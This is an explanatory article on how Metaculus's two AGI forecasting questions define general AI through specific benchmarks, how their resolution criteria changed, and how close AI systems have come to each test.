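# How Metaculus and other forecasting platforms define "general AI" by human performance

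## What do the two Metaculus questions require, and how has their wording changed?

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events and are scored on their accuracy. Two of its questions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. The "weak question", *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (posted by the account Anthony), opened on 18 January 2020. The "general question", Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened in August 2020 and sets harder tests. Journalists and researchers often quote the forecasts on both as dates for the arrival of AGI.

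A forecast on either question is a probability distribution over dates, perhaps with a peak a few years ahead and a long tail after it. Metaculus combines users' forecasts into a "community prediction". People usually quote its median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance under that prediction. In July 2025, the weak question's page showed a median of 2 May 2027, with a 25% chance of an announcement by 28 December 2025 and a 75% chance by 9 May 2030. The final 1.5% of the probability fell after 2200.

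People can score such forecasts only if they can agree afterwards on whether the event happened, which is difficult with "AGI" because the term is ambiguous. One forecaster may mean a program that converses like a person, and another a machine that could do most paid jobs, so they could disagree about whether the same system is AGI. Metaculus therefore attaches resolution criteria to each question, which are written conditions that decide the outcome, whatever the title may suggest.

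### The weak question

A copy of the weak question from March 2023, Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), preserves the full text. To count, a single system has to manage four things, which Anthony described as "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human":

- pass a Turing test reliably, at the standard set for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize;
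- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the Winogrande dataset;
- reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

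The SAT is an American university entrance exam, and its 75th percentile score in mathematics was 600 in 2016. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by common sense. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. Montezuma's Revenge is hard for learning programs because a player must make a long run of correct moves before scoring any points.

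The Turing test criterion depends on the Loebner Prize, a defunct yearly chatbot competition last held in 2019. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the format of the 2018 finals. In each of four rounds, four judges each spent 25 minutes exchanging text messages with one program and one human, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. Whoever settles the weak question will have to decide whether some newer test is close enough to this format.

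Metaculus administrators read the Loebner criterion as an adversarial test with "reasonably well informed judges", because old transcripts show that Loebner judges put Winograd schemas to the chatbots. A public demonstration in which passers-by chat with a program for a few minutes would presumably not count. This reading makes the criterion much harder than it looks, since an informed judge who finds one weak point can spend the rest of the conversation on it. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* rates it the hardest of the four criteria for that reason.

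It also means that a very capable chatbot could fail for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A judge could ask for something the developer has trained the system to refuse, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon, and take the refusal as proof that it is a machine. A chatbot could also fail by knowing too much. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018, observed that a person asked for the population of Norway is more likely to reply "no idea" than to give the exact figure. So somebody has to build, or at least adapt, a system to pass for human, because a model sold as a helpful assistant will probably not do so without changes.

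### The general question

Complaints about the weak question came early. Forecasters pointed out in 2020 that its tests fell well short of what most people meant by AGI, and that users who read only the title might be forecasting something else. The forecaster Matthew Barnett drafted a stronger question and opened the draft to comments before it went live. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a site where users bet on outcomes, preserves an older version of his criteria in full. Here the tests need only be "completable by at least some humans", and the system must:

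- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio files;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent kit, autonomously, given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people;
- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject, and 90% on average across subjects, in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
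- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming problems by Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues, at the first attempt.

This time the question defines "adversarial" to mean that the judges are instructed to ask interesting and difficult questions that favour the human participants, and to try to unmask the computer. In the APPS criterion, "top-1 strict accuracy" means that the system submits one program per problem, and that program must pass every test case. The system may not produce ten programs and keep the best one.

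The Turing test and model car requirements are both worded as abilities, and the machine must be able to pass the Turing test "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough for either. The criteria don't specify how many judges a Turing test needs or what share of them the machine must fool. Metaculus administrators decide whether a test was well designed.

Barnett later called this definition out of date and pointed to a newer Metaculus question with an updated one, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test* (2022). That test must also last at least two hours, but every judge and human participant must have expert knowledge of current AI and the ways it fails. An AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. In a trial with five humans, the AI would pass if half the judges each guessed that one of the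 humans was the AI. The general question's administrators don't have to follow these rules and could accept a looser test or insist on a stricter one.

### One system, and who decides

Both questions require a "unified" system. In the weak question, such a system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and name objects while it plays the game. In the general question, the same clause covers exam answers and the assembly of the car. Under both questions' wording, the clause is meant to rule out a bundle of specialised programs behind a common front end, such as a chess-style game player, an exam solver and a chatbot with a switch between them. It is not meant as an extra test of introspection.

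How much generality the clause guarantees is debatable. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021) granted that the weak question was easier than full human-level intelligence, but suggested that a system would still need "some kind of impressive general intelligence" to succeed in such different domains. However, the clause does not seem to forbid training for the tests. A developer could take one large neural network and train it further on SAT mathematics, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The network would then do all three and could talk about what it was doing, but might not be much good at a fourth task unlike them. The 100-hour limit on play does not rule this out, because it does not mention earlier practice on similar games. This objection is weaker for the Turing test, because the judges choose the topics and a developer cannot prepare for all of them.

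The rules for settling the two questions differ in a way that is easy to miss. In the older text on Manifold, the general question has three routes to resolution, and the earliest one to succeed decides it:

1. someone directly demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria;
2. the developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can meet them;
3. a committee of the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing rules, by majority vote, that a system meets them.

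The weak question has only the first two. It provides for a vote by the author and two experts only "in case of contention", to settle a dispute about a system that somebody has put forward. Suppose a company releases a model without mentioning the four tests, and nobody runs them all on it. The general question's committee could still examine the evidence and declare the criteria met, but the weak question, read strictly, could not resolve until there was a demonstration or a statement.

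The second route does not require a developer to publish any test results, provided that its statement is confident and credible. A company with a financial interest in having built the first general AI might well be confident, and the criteria do not explain what makes a statement credible.

Both questions resolve to the date when a talk, paper, press release or other public report first describes the system and its capabilities, even if the ruling comes later. If a laboratory published a paper in March and the committee approved the system in November, the question would resolve to March. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) points out that the forecasts are for when such systems become publicly known, which may be later than when they first exist.

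### Changes to the wording

Metaculus has edited both questions while forecasting was under way. Comparing copies from different dates gives a partial chronology.

| Question | Older wording | Later wording | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Defines "an artificial general intelligence" | Defines an "AI system" | By March 2023 |
| Weak | Fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | No limit | Apparently 2024 or later |
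| General | "Artificial general intelligence" in the title | "General AI system" | Uncertain |
| General | 75% in every MMLU subject and a 90% mean | 90% mean only | By February 2026 |
| General | Closes in 2199 | Closes in 2080 | Between October 2025 and March 2026 |

The name changes affect how people read the questions more than how they resolve. In February 2021, *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* still described the weak question as defining the "first AGI". Our World in Data's March 2023 copy uses "AI system" instead, with the four tests otherwise unchanged. Metaculus has also dropped the phrase from the general question's title, although it remains in the page's web address. Anyone who reports these forecasts as dates for AGI is now using a label that Metaculus has removed.

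Removing the SAT limit mattered more. Under the old rule, a system could train on any other mathematics problems but on fewer than ten SAT exams. That was a reasonable way to tell reasoning from memory in January 2020. It became nearly unworkable once developers trained language models on much of the public internet, where old exams are plentiful, and stopped disclosing what the training data contained. In 2024 forecasters were still citing the limit as a reason to expect a late date, and one had said it would be unfair to lose a forecast because Metaculus changed the rule. Later copies of the question require only that the system work from images of the exam pages, so forecasters who had predicted a late date because of the limit now had forecasts on a different event.

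The general question has a longer history of revision than its surviving copies show. It opened in August 2020, but its present criteria use MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues first posted that September, APPS, which followed in May 2021, and a "circa-2021" model kit. Some of these criteria must therefore have replaced or supplemented earlier ones. The copy that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* stored on 15 March 2026 links the kit to a web page archived on 9 January 2025, so the question was edited at least once more in 2025 or later.

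That copy also lacks the 75% floor on MMLU, as did the text in February 2026. Take a system that scores 91% in 56 of the subjects and 60% in the remaining one. Its mean is

(56 × 91 + 60) / 57 ≈ 90.5%.

The system fails under the older wording, because 60% is below the floor, but passes under the newer one. Even if it scored 34% in its weak subject, when random guessing among MMLU's four options gives about 25%, scores of 91% in all the others would bring the mean to exactly 90%. The floor made the criterion a test of breadth, because one low score was enough to fail, whereas the mean lets high scores in other subjects make up for it. It is unclear why Metaculus dropped the floor. One practical reason for doing so is that a few wrong answer keys in one subject could have failed a system that knew the material, but the change also makes the test easier.

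The new closing date has less effect on the forecast. It shortens the range over which users can spread their probability, so someone who expects general AI in the twenty-second century can no longer specify when in that century, but this hardly affects a median in the 2030s. The weak question kept its closing date of 1 January 2200 at least until October 2025.

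## Which humans does each test take as its standard?

Anthony described the weak question's tests as easy for "a typical college-educated human". The general question's tests, in Manifold's copy, need only be "completable by at least some humans". A typical graduate is near the middle of a very large group, whereas a test that only a few dozen people in the world could pass would still meet the general question's standard. That standard is also ambiguous. It could mean that some people can pass all four tests, or only that some people can pass each test, perhaps different people each time, in which case there might be no one who could pass all four.

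Neither description is itself a criterion, so the standard within each test matters more.

| Question | Test | People taken as the standard | Threshold | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Turing test | The contest's human participants | Fool half the judges | Varies with the judges |
| Weak | WinoGrande | Crowd workers | 90% | 94.0%, by majority vote |
| Weak | SAT mathematics | Students who sit the exam | 75th percentile | 600 points in 2016 |
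| Weak | Montezuma's Revenge | Unstated | 24 rooms in under 100 hours | None given |
| General | Turing test | The test's human participants | Pass reliably over two hours | None given |
| General | Model kit | Unstated, in effect a patient hobbyist | Satisfactory assembly | None given |
| General | MMLU | Specialists in each subject | 90% on average | 89.8% for experts (estimate), 34.5% for crowd workers |
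| General | APPS | Programmers at job-interview level | 90% at the first attempt | None given |

These tests set three different kinds of standard: being indistinguishable from a person, reaching a score, and learning something within a time limit.

### Being indistinguishable from a person

A Turing test compares the machine with its human participants, but its difficulty depends just as much on the judges. The 2018 Loebner finals, with four judges and 25-minute rounds, were fairly demanding. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the less demanding first contest, held in Boston in 1991, where Shieber was a referee. The organisers recruited both judges and human participants through a newspaper advertisement, choosing people with no special expertise in computer science. Ten judges spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two humans. Each conversation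 had to stay on one topic, and the rules forbade "trickery or guile". The winning program's topic was "whimsical conversation", which made almost any nonsensical reply acceptable, and five of the ten judges took it for a human.

That is half the judges, the same share the silver medal required in 2018. Yet Shieber reported that computer experts could easily tell the programs from the people. Fooling half the judges therefore means little unless we know who the judges are and what they may ask.

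In Boston, three judges classed Cynthia Clay, a human whose topic was Shakespeare, as a computer, at least one of them because she seemed to know too much about it for a human. The general question's MMLU criterion tests for specialist knowledge in 57 subjects, but a system may have to hide that knowledge to pass the question's Turing test.

Even a flawless imitation would often miss the silver medal. If the judges cannot tell the program from the person, each choice between them is a coin toss, and the chance of fooling at least two judges out of four is

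1 − (1/16 + 4/16) = 11/16 ≈ 69%.

Such a program would fail almost a third of contests by chance, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement to pass "reliably". Adding judges would lower its chance of passing towards 50%, because the pass mark is exactly half. Barnett's later Turing test question largely avoids this problem, because an AI wins over a judge by seeming more human than one participant in five. With five human participants, a flawless imitation would do so with about five judges in six.

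### Reaching a score

The Winograd criterion appears to use ordinary people as its standard. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) reported that humans answered 94.0% of its questions correctly, but this figure is based on the majority vote of three paid online workers on each question. If each worker independently has a probability p of being right, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 94% when p is about 85%. People tend to stumble over the same awkward sentences, so voting helps less than this formula implies. A single worker's accuracy was therefore probably between 85% and 94%, and the criterion's 90% threshold could be above or below it.

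Sakaguchi and colleagues had also discarded about a third of the questions they collected. They kept a question only if most of the workers who checked it chose the right answer, agreed that it was unambiguous, and could not solve it by simple word association. This filter suits a test of common sense, but it raises the human score.

Results on the original Winograd schemas are a better guide to how individuals perform. *Experience and Prediction* (2023) describes an experiment in which 407 fluent English speakers averaged 92% and took about 15 seconds per schema. On some schemas they averaged 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

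Human baselines in other language tests have similar problems. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found that the human scores in SuperGLUE, a widely used collection of such tests, also came from majority votes. For some tasks, SuperGLUE's creators admitted only workers who had performed at or above the median in training, so a machine that beats those scores has outperformed the combined answers of better-than-average workers.

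The SAT criterion uses a percentile, so the standard depends on who takes the exam. Most test-takers are teenagers hoping to go to an American university, which leaves out most adults. About three-quarters of test-takers score below the 75th percentile. Graduates as a group would probably have done better than that, because universities select for high scores, but calling a 75th-percentile score "easily completable" by a typical graduate exaggerates how easy it is, especially since many graduates have not done any algebra for years.

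MMLU sets a much higher standard. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) found that crowd workers without specialist training scored 34.5%. Random guessing scores 25% on average, so these workers did about as well as people who knew one answer in eight and guessed the rest.

In the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that experts would score 89.8%. They based this on the scores of people at the 95th percentile on the real exams behind the questions, such as about 87% on the US medical licensing exams, rather than testing a panel of experts. Where they had no data, they made an "educated guess". The general question's 90% is just above this estimate, so it corresponds roughly to beating 19 out of 20 candidates in every field.

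For programming, the standard is the difficulty of job interview problems. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) collects problems from coding websites and sorts them by the sites' own difficulty ratings. It says most programmers with one or two years' experience can manage the introductory problems. The interview-level problems are harder and may need data structures such as trees or graphs. The paper gives no human score for either level, so it is unclear whether a programmer good enough to be hired would solve 90% of the interview problems or only half. The test set has 3,000 interview-level problems. The one-submission rule is stricter than an interview, where a candidate can usually talk through a mistake and correct it.

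The model car test is pass or fail. Someone has to judge the assembly satisfactory, but the criterion sets no time limit and doesn't indicate how many adults could finish the kit. The implied standard is a hobbyist with steady hands, who might well take weeks to build it.

### Learning within a time limit

Montezuma's Revenge is the only criterion in either question that directly tests how quickly a system learns. In the opening room alone, a player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) therefore treats the number of rooms reached as a good measure of ability, as the weak question does.

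A player can finish the first level after visiting only 15 of its 24 rooms, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026). The criterion of seeing all 24 may therefore require visiting nine rooms that an efficient player would skip.

It is hard to say how a typical graduate would do. *First return, then explore* (2020) gives the human world record as 1.2 million points, but an exceptional player set that record, and a points total does not show how many rooms a player has seen. The weak question gives no human measurement to justify its 100-hour limit. A persistent adult could probably explore the level in much less time, but this is a guess.

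The 100-hour limit also means something different for people and machines. Human players bring common sense to an unfamiliar game, as *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) points out. They expect a key to open a door before they have tried it. An adult begins the 100 hours with decades of relevant experience, while a program that starts from nothing has to discover by trial and error what keys are for. A system already trained on large amounts of text and video is closer to the adult's position.

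### One person or many?

A system has to meet every criterion in a question, so passing the whole list is harder than passing its hardest item. In the weak question, the SAT criterion alone rules out about three-quarters of the students who take the exam. Still, many people could probably pass all four tests, and they would not be especially remarkable.

The general question, by contrast, in effect describes a team of specialists, because there may be nobody who can pass all of its tests. To reach a mean of 90% on MMLU, a person who matched the crowd workers' average of 34.5% in the subjects she didn't know would need perfect scores in 49 of the 57 subjects. Some subjects are at school level, but others include professional law and professional medicine, and few people train for both. She would also have to pass coding interviews and build the car.

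*Barnettian AGI*, an Alignment Forum post that reproduces both Metaculus lists among other definitions of AGI, objects to this kind of standard. It argues that if humans are general intelligences, most humans should be able to pass a test of general intelligence, and that almost none of the proposed tests meet this condition. It makes the same objection to requiring that an AGI be able to do half of all human jobs, since no individual can.

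A commenter disagreed about the jobs and was confident they could do more than half of them after about three weeks' training for each, language barriers aside. Another replied that this might be true of the jobs that half of all workers do, but not of half of all distinct occupations. "Can do" could mean what someone can do already or what they could learn to do. People are general mainly in what they could learn, but MMLU and APPS measure what a system can already do.

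*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard closer to an individual. Hendrycks also led the work on MMLU and APPS, but this definition requires the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult" and explicitly rejects a "superhuman aggregate" of what all such adults know. The paper calls its target human-level AI, as opposed to "economy-level" AI.

The objection is right that "human-level" is a misleading name for the general question's standard, but that doesn't make the standard too high for its purpose. Broad knowledge is much easier for a machine to acquire than for a person, because developers can train one system on the textbooks of every profession at once, while a person needs years to study for one. Someone interested in how AI will affect the professions might reasonably want to know when one system can match many specialists.

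### Are the tests too narrow?

The lists can also seem too easy, because neither includes a project that lasts for months, such as running a laboratory or maintaining a large piece of software. They cover very little of what people do for a living, apart from the Turing tests, which might touch on anything. The general question also omits the weak question's learning test, so a system could satisfy it without showing that it can get better at a job over its first few weeks. The general question can therefore be too demanding in the range of subjects it covers and still too narrow in the kinds of ability it measures.

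*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a bad measure of intelligence is worse than none. It suggests that someone who defined happiness as the number of times a person smiles per day would understand happiness less well than before. On this view, giving a date for passing four tests could leave people worse informed about AGI than admitting that nobody can define it.

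The researchers who built the tests had practical reasons for choosing something easy to check. Hendrycks and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in MMLU because free-form writing is notoriously hard to grade and has no standard metric. In the APPS paper, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that running a program on test cases is an objective way to check whether it works, and resembles how companies assess applicants. They compared this with BLEU, an automatic score for how closely a text resembles a reference answer. Models' BLEU scores rose on harder problems, even though the models solved fewer of them. This shows that a checkable measure can be badly misleading, but also that researchers can discover the problem and choose a better measure.

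Forecasters also need a question that somebody can settle, and even a concrete condition doesn't guarantee that. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) depended on a single award, and it resolved as "ambiguous" in March 2025, more than five years after the last contest. A question about when AI can do most paid work would be closer to what people care about, but people would argue much more over how to settle it.

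A proxy's usefulness depends on how well it predicts the abilities it doesn't measure. An exam result can tell an employer something about an applicant's other abilities because human abilities tend to go together, and nearly everyone who passes a hard exam can also remember last week's meeting. AI systems' abilities are much more uneven. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied their definition to GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, it got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A high exam score is therefore weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a person's.

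## Which of the tests have AI systems passed?

By December 2026, AI systems had passed most of the written tests, and one had played through several levels of Montezuma's Revenge. No system had passed the long Turing tests or assembled the model car.

| Question | Test | Closest result | Met as written? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Turing test | GPT-5 beat the human in 59% of 15-minute games | Unproven |
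| Weak | WinoGrande | 96.1% | Yes |
| Weak | SAT mathematics | 700 points, against 600 needed | Almost certainly |
| Weak | Montezuma's Revenge | GPT-6 Astra played through level 3 | Disputed |
| General | Turing test | No known two-hour test | No |
| General | Model kit | Robots assembled simple furniture | No |
| General | MMLU | 92.3% | Yes, without the old 75% floor |
| General | APPS | No known score near 90% | Unproven |

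### The Turing tests

The strongest evidence comes from Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), first posted in 2025. Each judge chatted by text with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to pick the human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 185 of 254 games, or 73%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

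That figure depends on a detailed prompt, which told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The model won only 36% of its games when the prompt gave it some background and told it to convince the judge it was human, but gave it no character to play. In UC San Diego's press release about the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that the models can appear humanlike but are less able to work out what that takes. Jones and Bergen argue that the pass still counts because every program needs some instructions. Neither Metaculus question forbids a prompt, and the network is the same with or without one, so relying on a prompt probably wouldn't stop the weak question from resolving.

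The format is a bigger problem. A score of 73% is comfortably above the half that the Loebner silver medal required. If each of four judges independently had a 73% chance of choosing the program, it would fool at least two of them with probability

1 − 0.27⁴ − (4 × 0.73 × 0.27³) ≈ 94%.

But Loebner judges had 25 minutes per round, and the median game in this study lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages. The judges were psychology students and paid online workers. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The few judges who typed something bizarre, or tried a known trick such as telling the program to ignore its instructions, were the most accurate. The "reasonably well informed judges" that Metaculus administrators have in mind would presumably use these tactics more often. However, judges who knew more about language models, or used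 chatbots more, were no better at spotting them, so being well informed may help less than practice at identifying machines.

Jones and Bergen then ran a 15-minute version with 205 new participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they tested its successor, GPT-5, which won 89 of 150 games (59%). The change of model makes it hard to tell what effect the extra time had. Meta's Llama 3.1 allows a better comparison because it took part in both versions. Among online workers, it won 65% of the short games and 56% of the long ones, a drop that could be due to chance. The best models could therefore still pass as human to lay judges at 15 minutes.

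Other researchers have made the test harder, and the machines did much worse. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, paid a bonus to both the judge and the human participant if the judge identified them correctly, so the two worked together to identify the machine. In these five-minute games, judges spotted the program 71% of the time when it had a humanlike persona and 93% of the time when it didn't. When judges had two minutes with the program alone, they spotted it 44% of the time with the persona and 68% without it. *A Rigorous Turing Test* removed the time limit, and Rahimov and colleagues report that its judges identified GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, in 97% of games.

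These results show how much the format matters, but they are weak evidence about the best current systems. Rahimov and colleagues used a very small version of Llama, with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and only about 30 judges in each of the harder conditions. GPT-4 Turbo is also several generations old. A recent model with a good persona might do far better under the same rules.

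The general question's two-hour test, which includes images and audio as well as text, is further from anything researchers have tried. Jones and Bergen left tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges, to future work. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations, and human judges classified about 73% of the dialogues correctly. A voice message is easier to fake than live speech because the system has more time to produce it, but a judge who can ask for one at any moment still has another way to identify the machine.

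The closest planned match is a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on whether a computer will pass a Turing test by 2029. Under its terms, as quoted in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, three judges each interview one computer and three humans for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours. Laboratories have not run such a test, and one reason may be that it costs much more than an exam that a computer can mark. A developer also gains little commercially from showing that its assistant can pose as a person.

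Two other Metaculus questions could have settled whether an AI system has passed the shorter test, but neither has. Metaculus resolved question 8025, on the Loebner silver medal, as ambiguous because the contest had lapsed, so the result is not evidence that machines failed. Only five people had forecast on it. Question 73, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, attracted 791 forecasters, who put the chance at 60%. In December 2024 it was closed to new forecasts and awaiting resolution.

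### The written tests

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote that AI had passed all of the weak question's four tests except the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. The Turing test claim is generous, for the reasons above. He is right that AI has passed the other two tests, although he named the wrong model for one of them.

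AI systems have met the 90% threshold on WinoGrande since at least 2022. In 2020, OpenAI reported a best score of 77.7% for GPT-3, which also fell just short of 90% on the older and easier Winograd schemas. Google's ST-MoE scored 96.1% in 2022, above the human score of 94.0%, after further training on WinoGrande's practice questions. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 87.5%, and Google reported 90.9% for PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model.

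OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, around the 89th percentile, and the weak question requires only the 75th. OpenAI's test differed slightly from the criterion, which requires the system to work from images of the exam pages. OpenAI typed in the questions and added pictures only where a question needed them. The diagrams made little difference, since a version of GPT-4 that could not see pictures scored 690. The remaining difference is reading printed text from an image, which current models do routinely.

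Google reported a mean of 90.0% on MMLU for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, and OpenAI reported 92.3% for o1 in 2024. Both scores meet the current wording of the general question. Scores have risen little since, partly because some of MMLU's official answers are wrong.

A team led by researchers at the University of Edinburgh checked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) and estimated that 6.5% contain an error. Some have a wrong answer marked as correct, and others are unclear or have two defensible answers. Suppose, as the worst case, that every one of these errors costs a well-informed system the mark. A system that knew everything would then score 93.5%, and to reach 90% a system would have to answer

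90 / 93.5 ≈ 96%

of the sound questions correctly. The criterion is therefore somewhat harder than it looks. It also means that the difference between 92% and 93% reveals almost nothing about knowledge, and a score of 98% would be suspicious, because a system could get there only by reproducing the mistakes. The likeliest way to do that is to have seen the answers in training.

The errors are also concentrated in some subjects. In virology, the team found problems in 57% of the questions they checked. A virologist with perfect knowledge of the subject could have missed the old 75% minimum, and a system that reached it might have done so partly by memorising the answer key.

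APPS is the only written test without a good published result. When Hendrycks and colleagues released it in 2021, their best model solved fewer than 1% of the interview-level problems. Developers now use newer programming tests and rarely report APPS scores, so there is no known result near the required 90%. Indirect evidence suggests that current systems could get close. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its o3 model performed better than 99.8% of competitors on Codeforces, a programming contest site that was the source of some APPS problems.

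A contest rating can't replace the APPS score, though, because APPS has its own flaws. Some problems have several correct outputs but a stored test that accepts only one, so a correct program can fail. Wrong programs can also pass. For their 2022 paper on AlphaCode, DeepMind's researchers inspected a sample of programs that had passed every APPS test and found that about 60% were wrong. To settle the matter, someone would need to run a current model on all 3,000 interview-level problems, with one attempt each, which would cost little.

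### Montezuma's Revenge

The game was hard for machines because its rewards are sparse. A program trained by reinforcement learning starts by pressing buttons mostly at random, then repeats whatever led to points. Random play scores points within seconds in many Atari games, but in Montezuma's Revenge the first points come from a key on the far side of the opening room, and a wrong step on the way usually kills the player. The Atari joystick and button allow 18 combinations, so the chance of making ten particular choices in a row at random is one in 18¹⁰, or about one in 3.6 trillion. The real odds are better because many variations on the route also work, but a program that never reaches the key gets no points to learn from.

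DeepMind's best-known Atari program scored zero on the game in 2015. A year later, *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. The program then explored 15 rooms, against two without the bonus. In 2018 OpenAI used a similar idea to finish the first level occasionally, after about two billion frames of play. At 60 frames per second, the weak question's 100 hours come to

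100 × 3,600 × 60 = 21.6 million frames,

so OpenAI's program had used roughly 90 times the allowance. *First return, then explore* later beat the human record with a program that saved promising positions and restarted from them, which nobody can do with a joystick. All of these were specialised programs, and none could have sat the SAT.

In September 2026 the investor Joey Krug posted a video of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newly released general model, playing through level 3. He doubted that the run met the detailed criteria, because the game was often paused.

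The pauses are probably less of a problem than Krug feared. A language model may need many seconds to choose a move, so whoever runs it has to pause the game each time. The criterion allows "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play", and the word "equivalent" suggests that only time inside the game counts. A playthrough of three levels would then use a tiny part of the allowance. A stricter reader could argue that real-time play means reacting at the speed of the game, as a human must. Pausing the game removes most of the difficulty of timing a jump over a moving skull.

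The room count is a stronger objection, because a player can finish the first level without seeing nine of its rooms. TASVideos' *Montezuma's Revenge* says that later pyramids in the Commodore 64 version add traps, enemies and dark rooms, but the aim on each level is still to reach the treasure room at the bottom. Completing three levels therefore does not prove that Astra saw all 24 rooms in any of them. A list of the rooms it entered would settle this, and a system that can reach level 3 could almost certainly visit the rest if told to.

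Whether Astra used "just visual inputs" depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a game. A harness might pass on only the picture, or it might add the player's coordinates, a map or notes from earlier attempts. A video of the screen cannot show what information the model received. These choices can greatly change a result. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's earlier reasoning.

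The criterion also requires the system to "learn" the game. Montezuma's Revenge came out in the 1980s, and maps and walkthroughs are all over the internet, so Astra had very likely read how to beat it. The criterion does not exclude reading about the game beforehand, though a purist could say that Astra recalled a solution. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that Astra can learn games it has never seen. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a harder version of the learning test, with a limit of 30 minutes, and was still open in November 2025.

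### The model car

No one appears to have shown a machine building the Ferrari kit, or anything as intricate, from its printed instructions. The nearest demonstrations involve furniture. In 2018, researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore had two robot arms assemble the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes, but they had worked out the order of the steps themselves. *Manual2Skill* (2025) automated part of that planning with a model trained on images and text. The system read the drawings in IKEA manuals, worked out which parts to join and in what order, and guided a robot arm through the assembly of several real items.

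Assembling furniture is the right kind of task because the instructions were written for people. But a 1:8 model car probably has hundreds of parts, many of them tiny, while such furniture has a few large ones. A part fitted slightly wrong early on can spoil a later step. The general question assumes that the system already has suitable robotic hardware, so it mainly tests the software, but a developer still needs a robot hand good enough to do the work.

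### Why both questions are still open

On 26 October 2026, both questions were still unresolved on Metaculus and had live forecasts. The general question is unresolved because AI systems have not passed the model-car assembly test or the two-hour Turing test. AI systems are closer to meeting the criteria of the weak question, and people can reasonably disagree about whether they already have.

One obstacle is that the successes belong to different systems. Mollick's three passes came from three models, and the Atari run from a fourth. The weak question requires a single system to pass every test, though not necessarily on the same day. Astra, the obvious candidate, would almost certainly pass the SAT and the Winograd schemas, but nobody seems to have published a Turing test of it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compared Astra's results with a long list of proposed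 tests, could cite only "prior GPT evidence" for the Turing test. It also warned that a single system may not have all the abilities that several systems have shown between them.

OpenAI could try to satisfy the weak question without running a new test, because a confident and credible statement from the developers is enough. Its president, Greg Brockman, came close in September 2026 when he said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But as AGI Society points out, he did not specify a definition or a test. His remark is too general to count, because the developers must state that the system can meet the question's four criteria.

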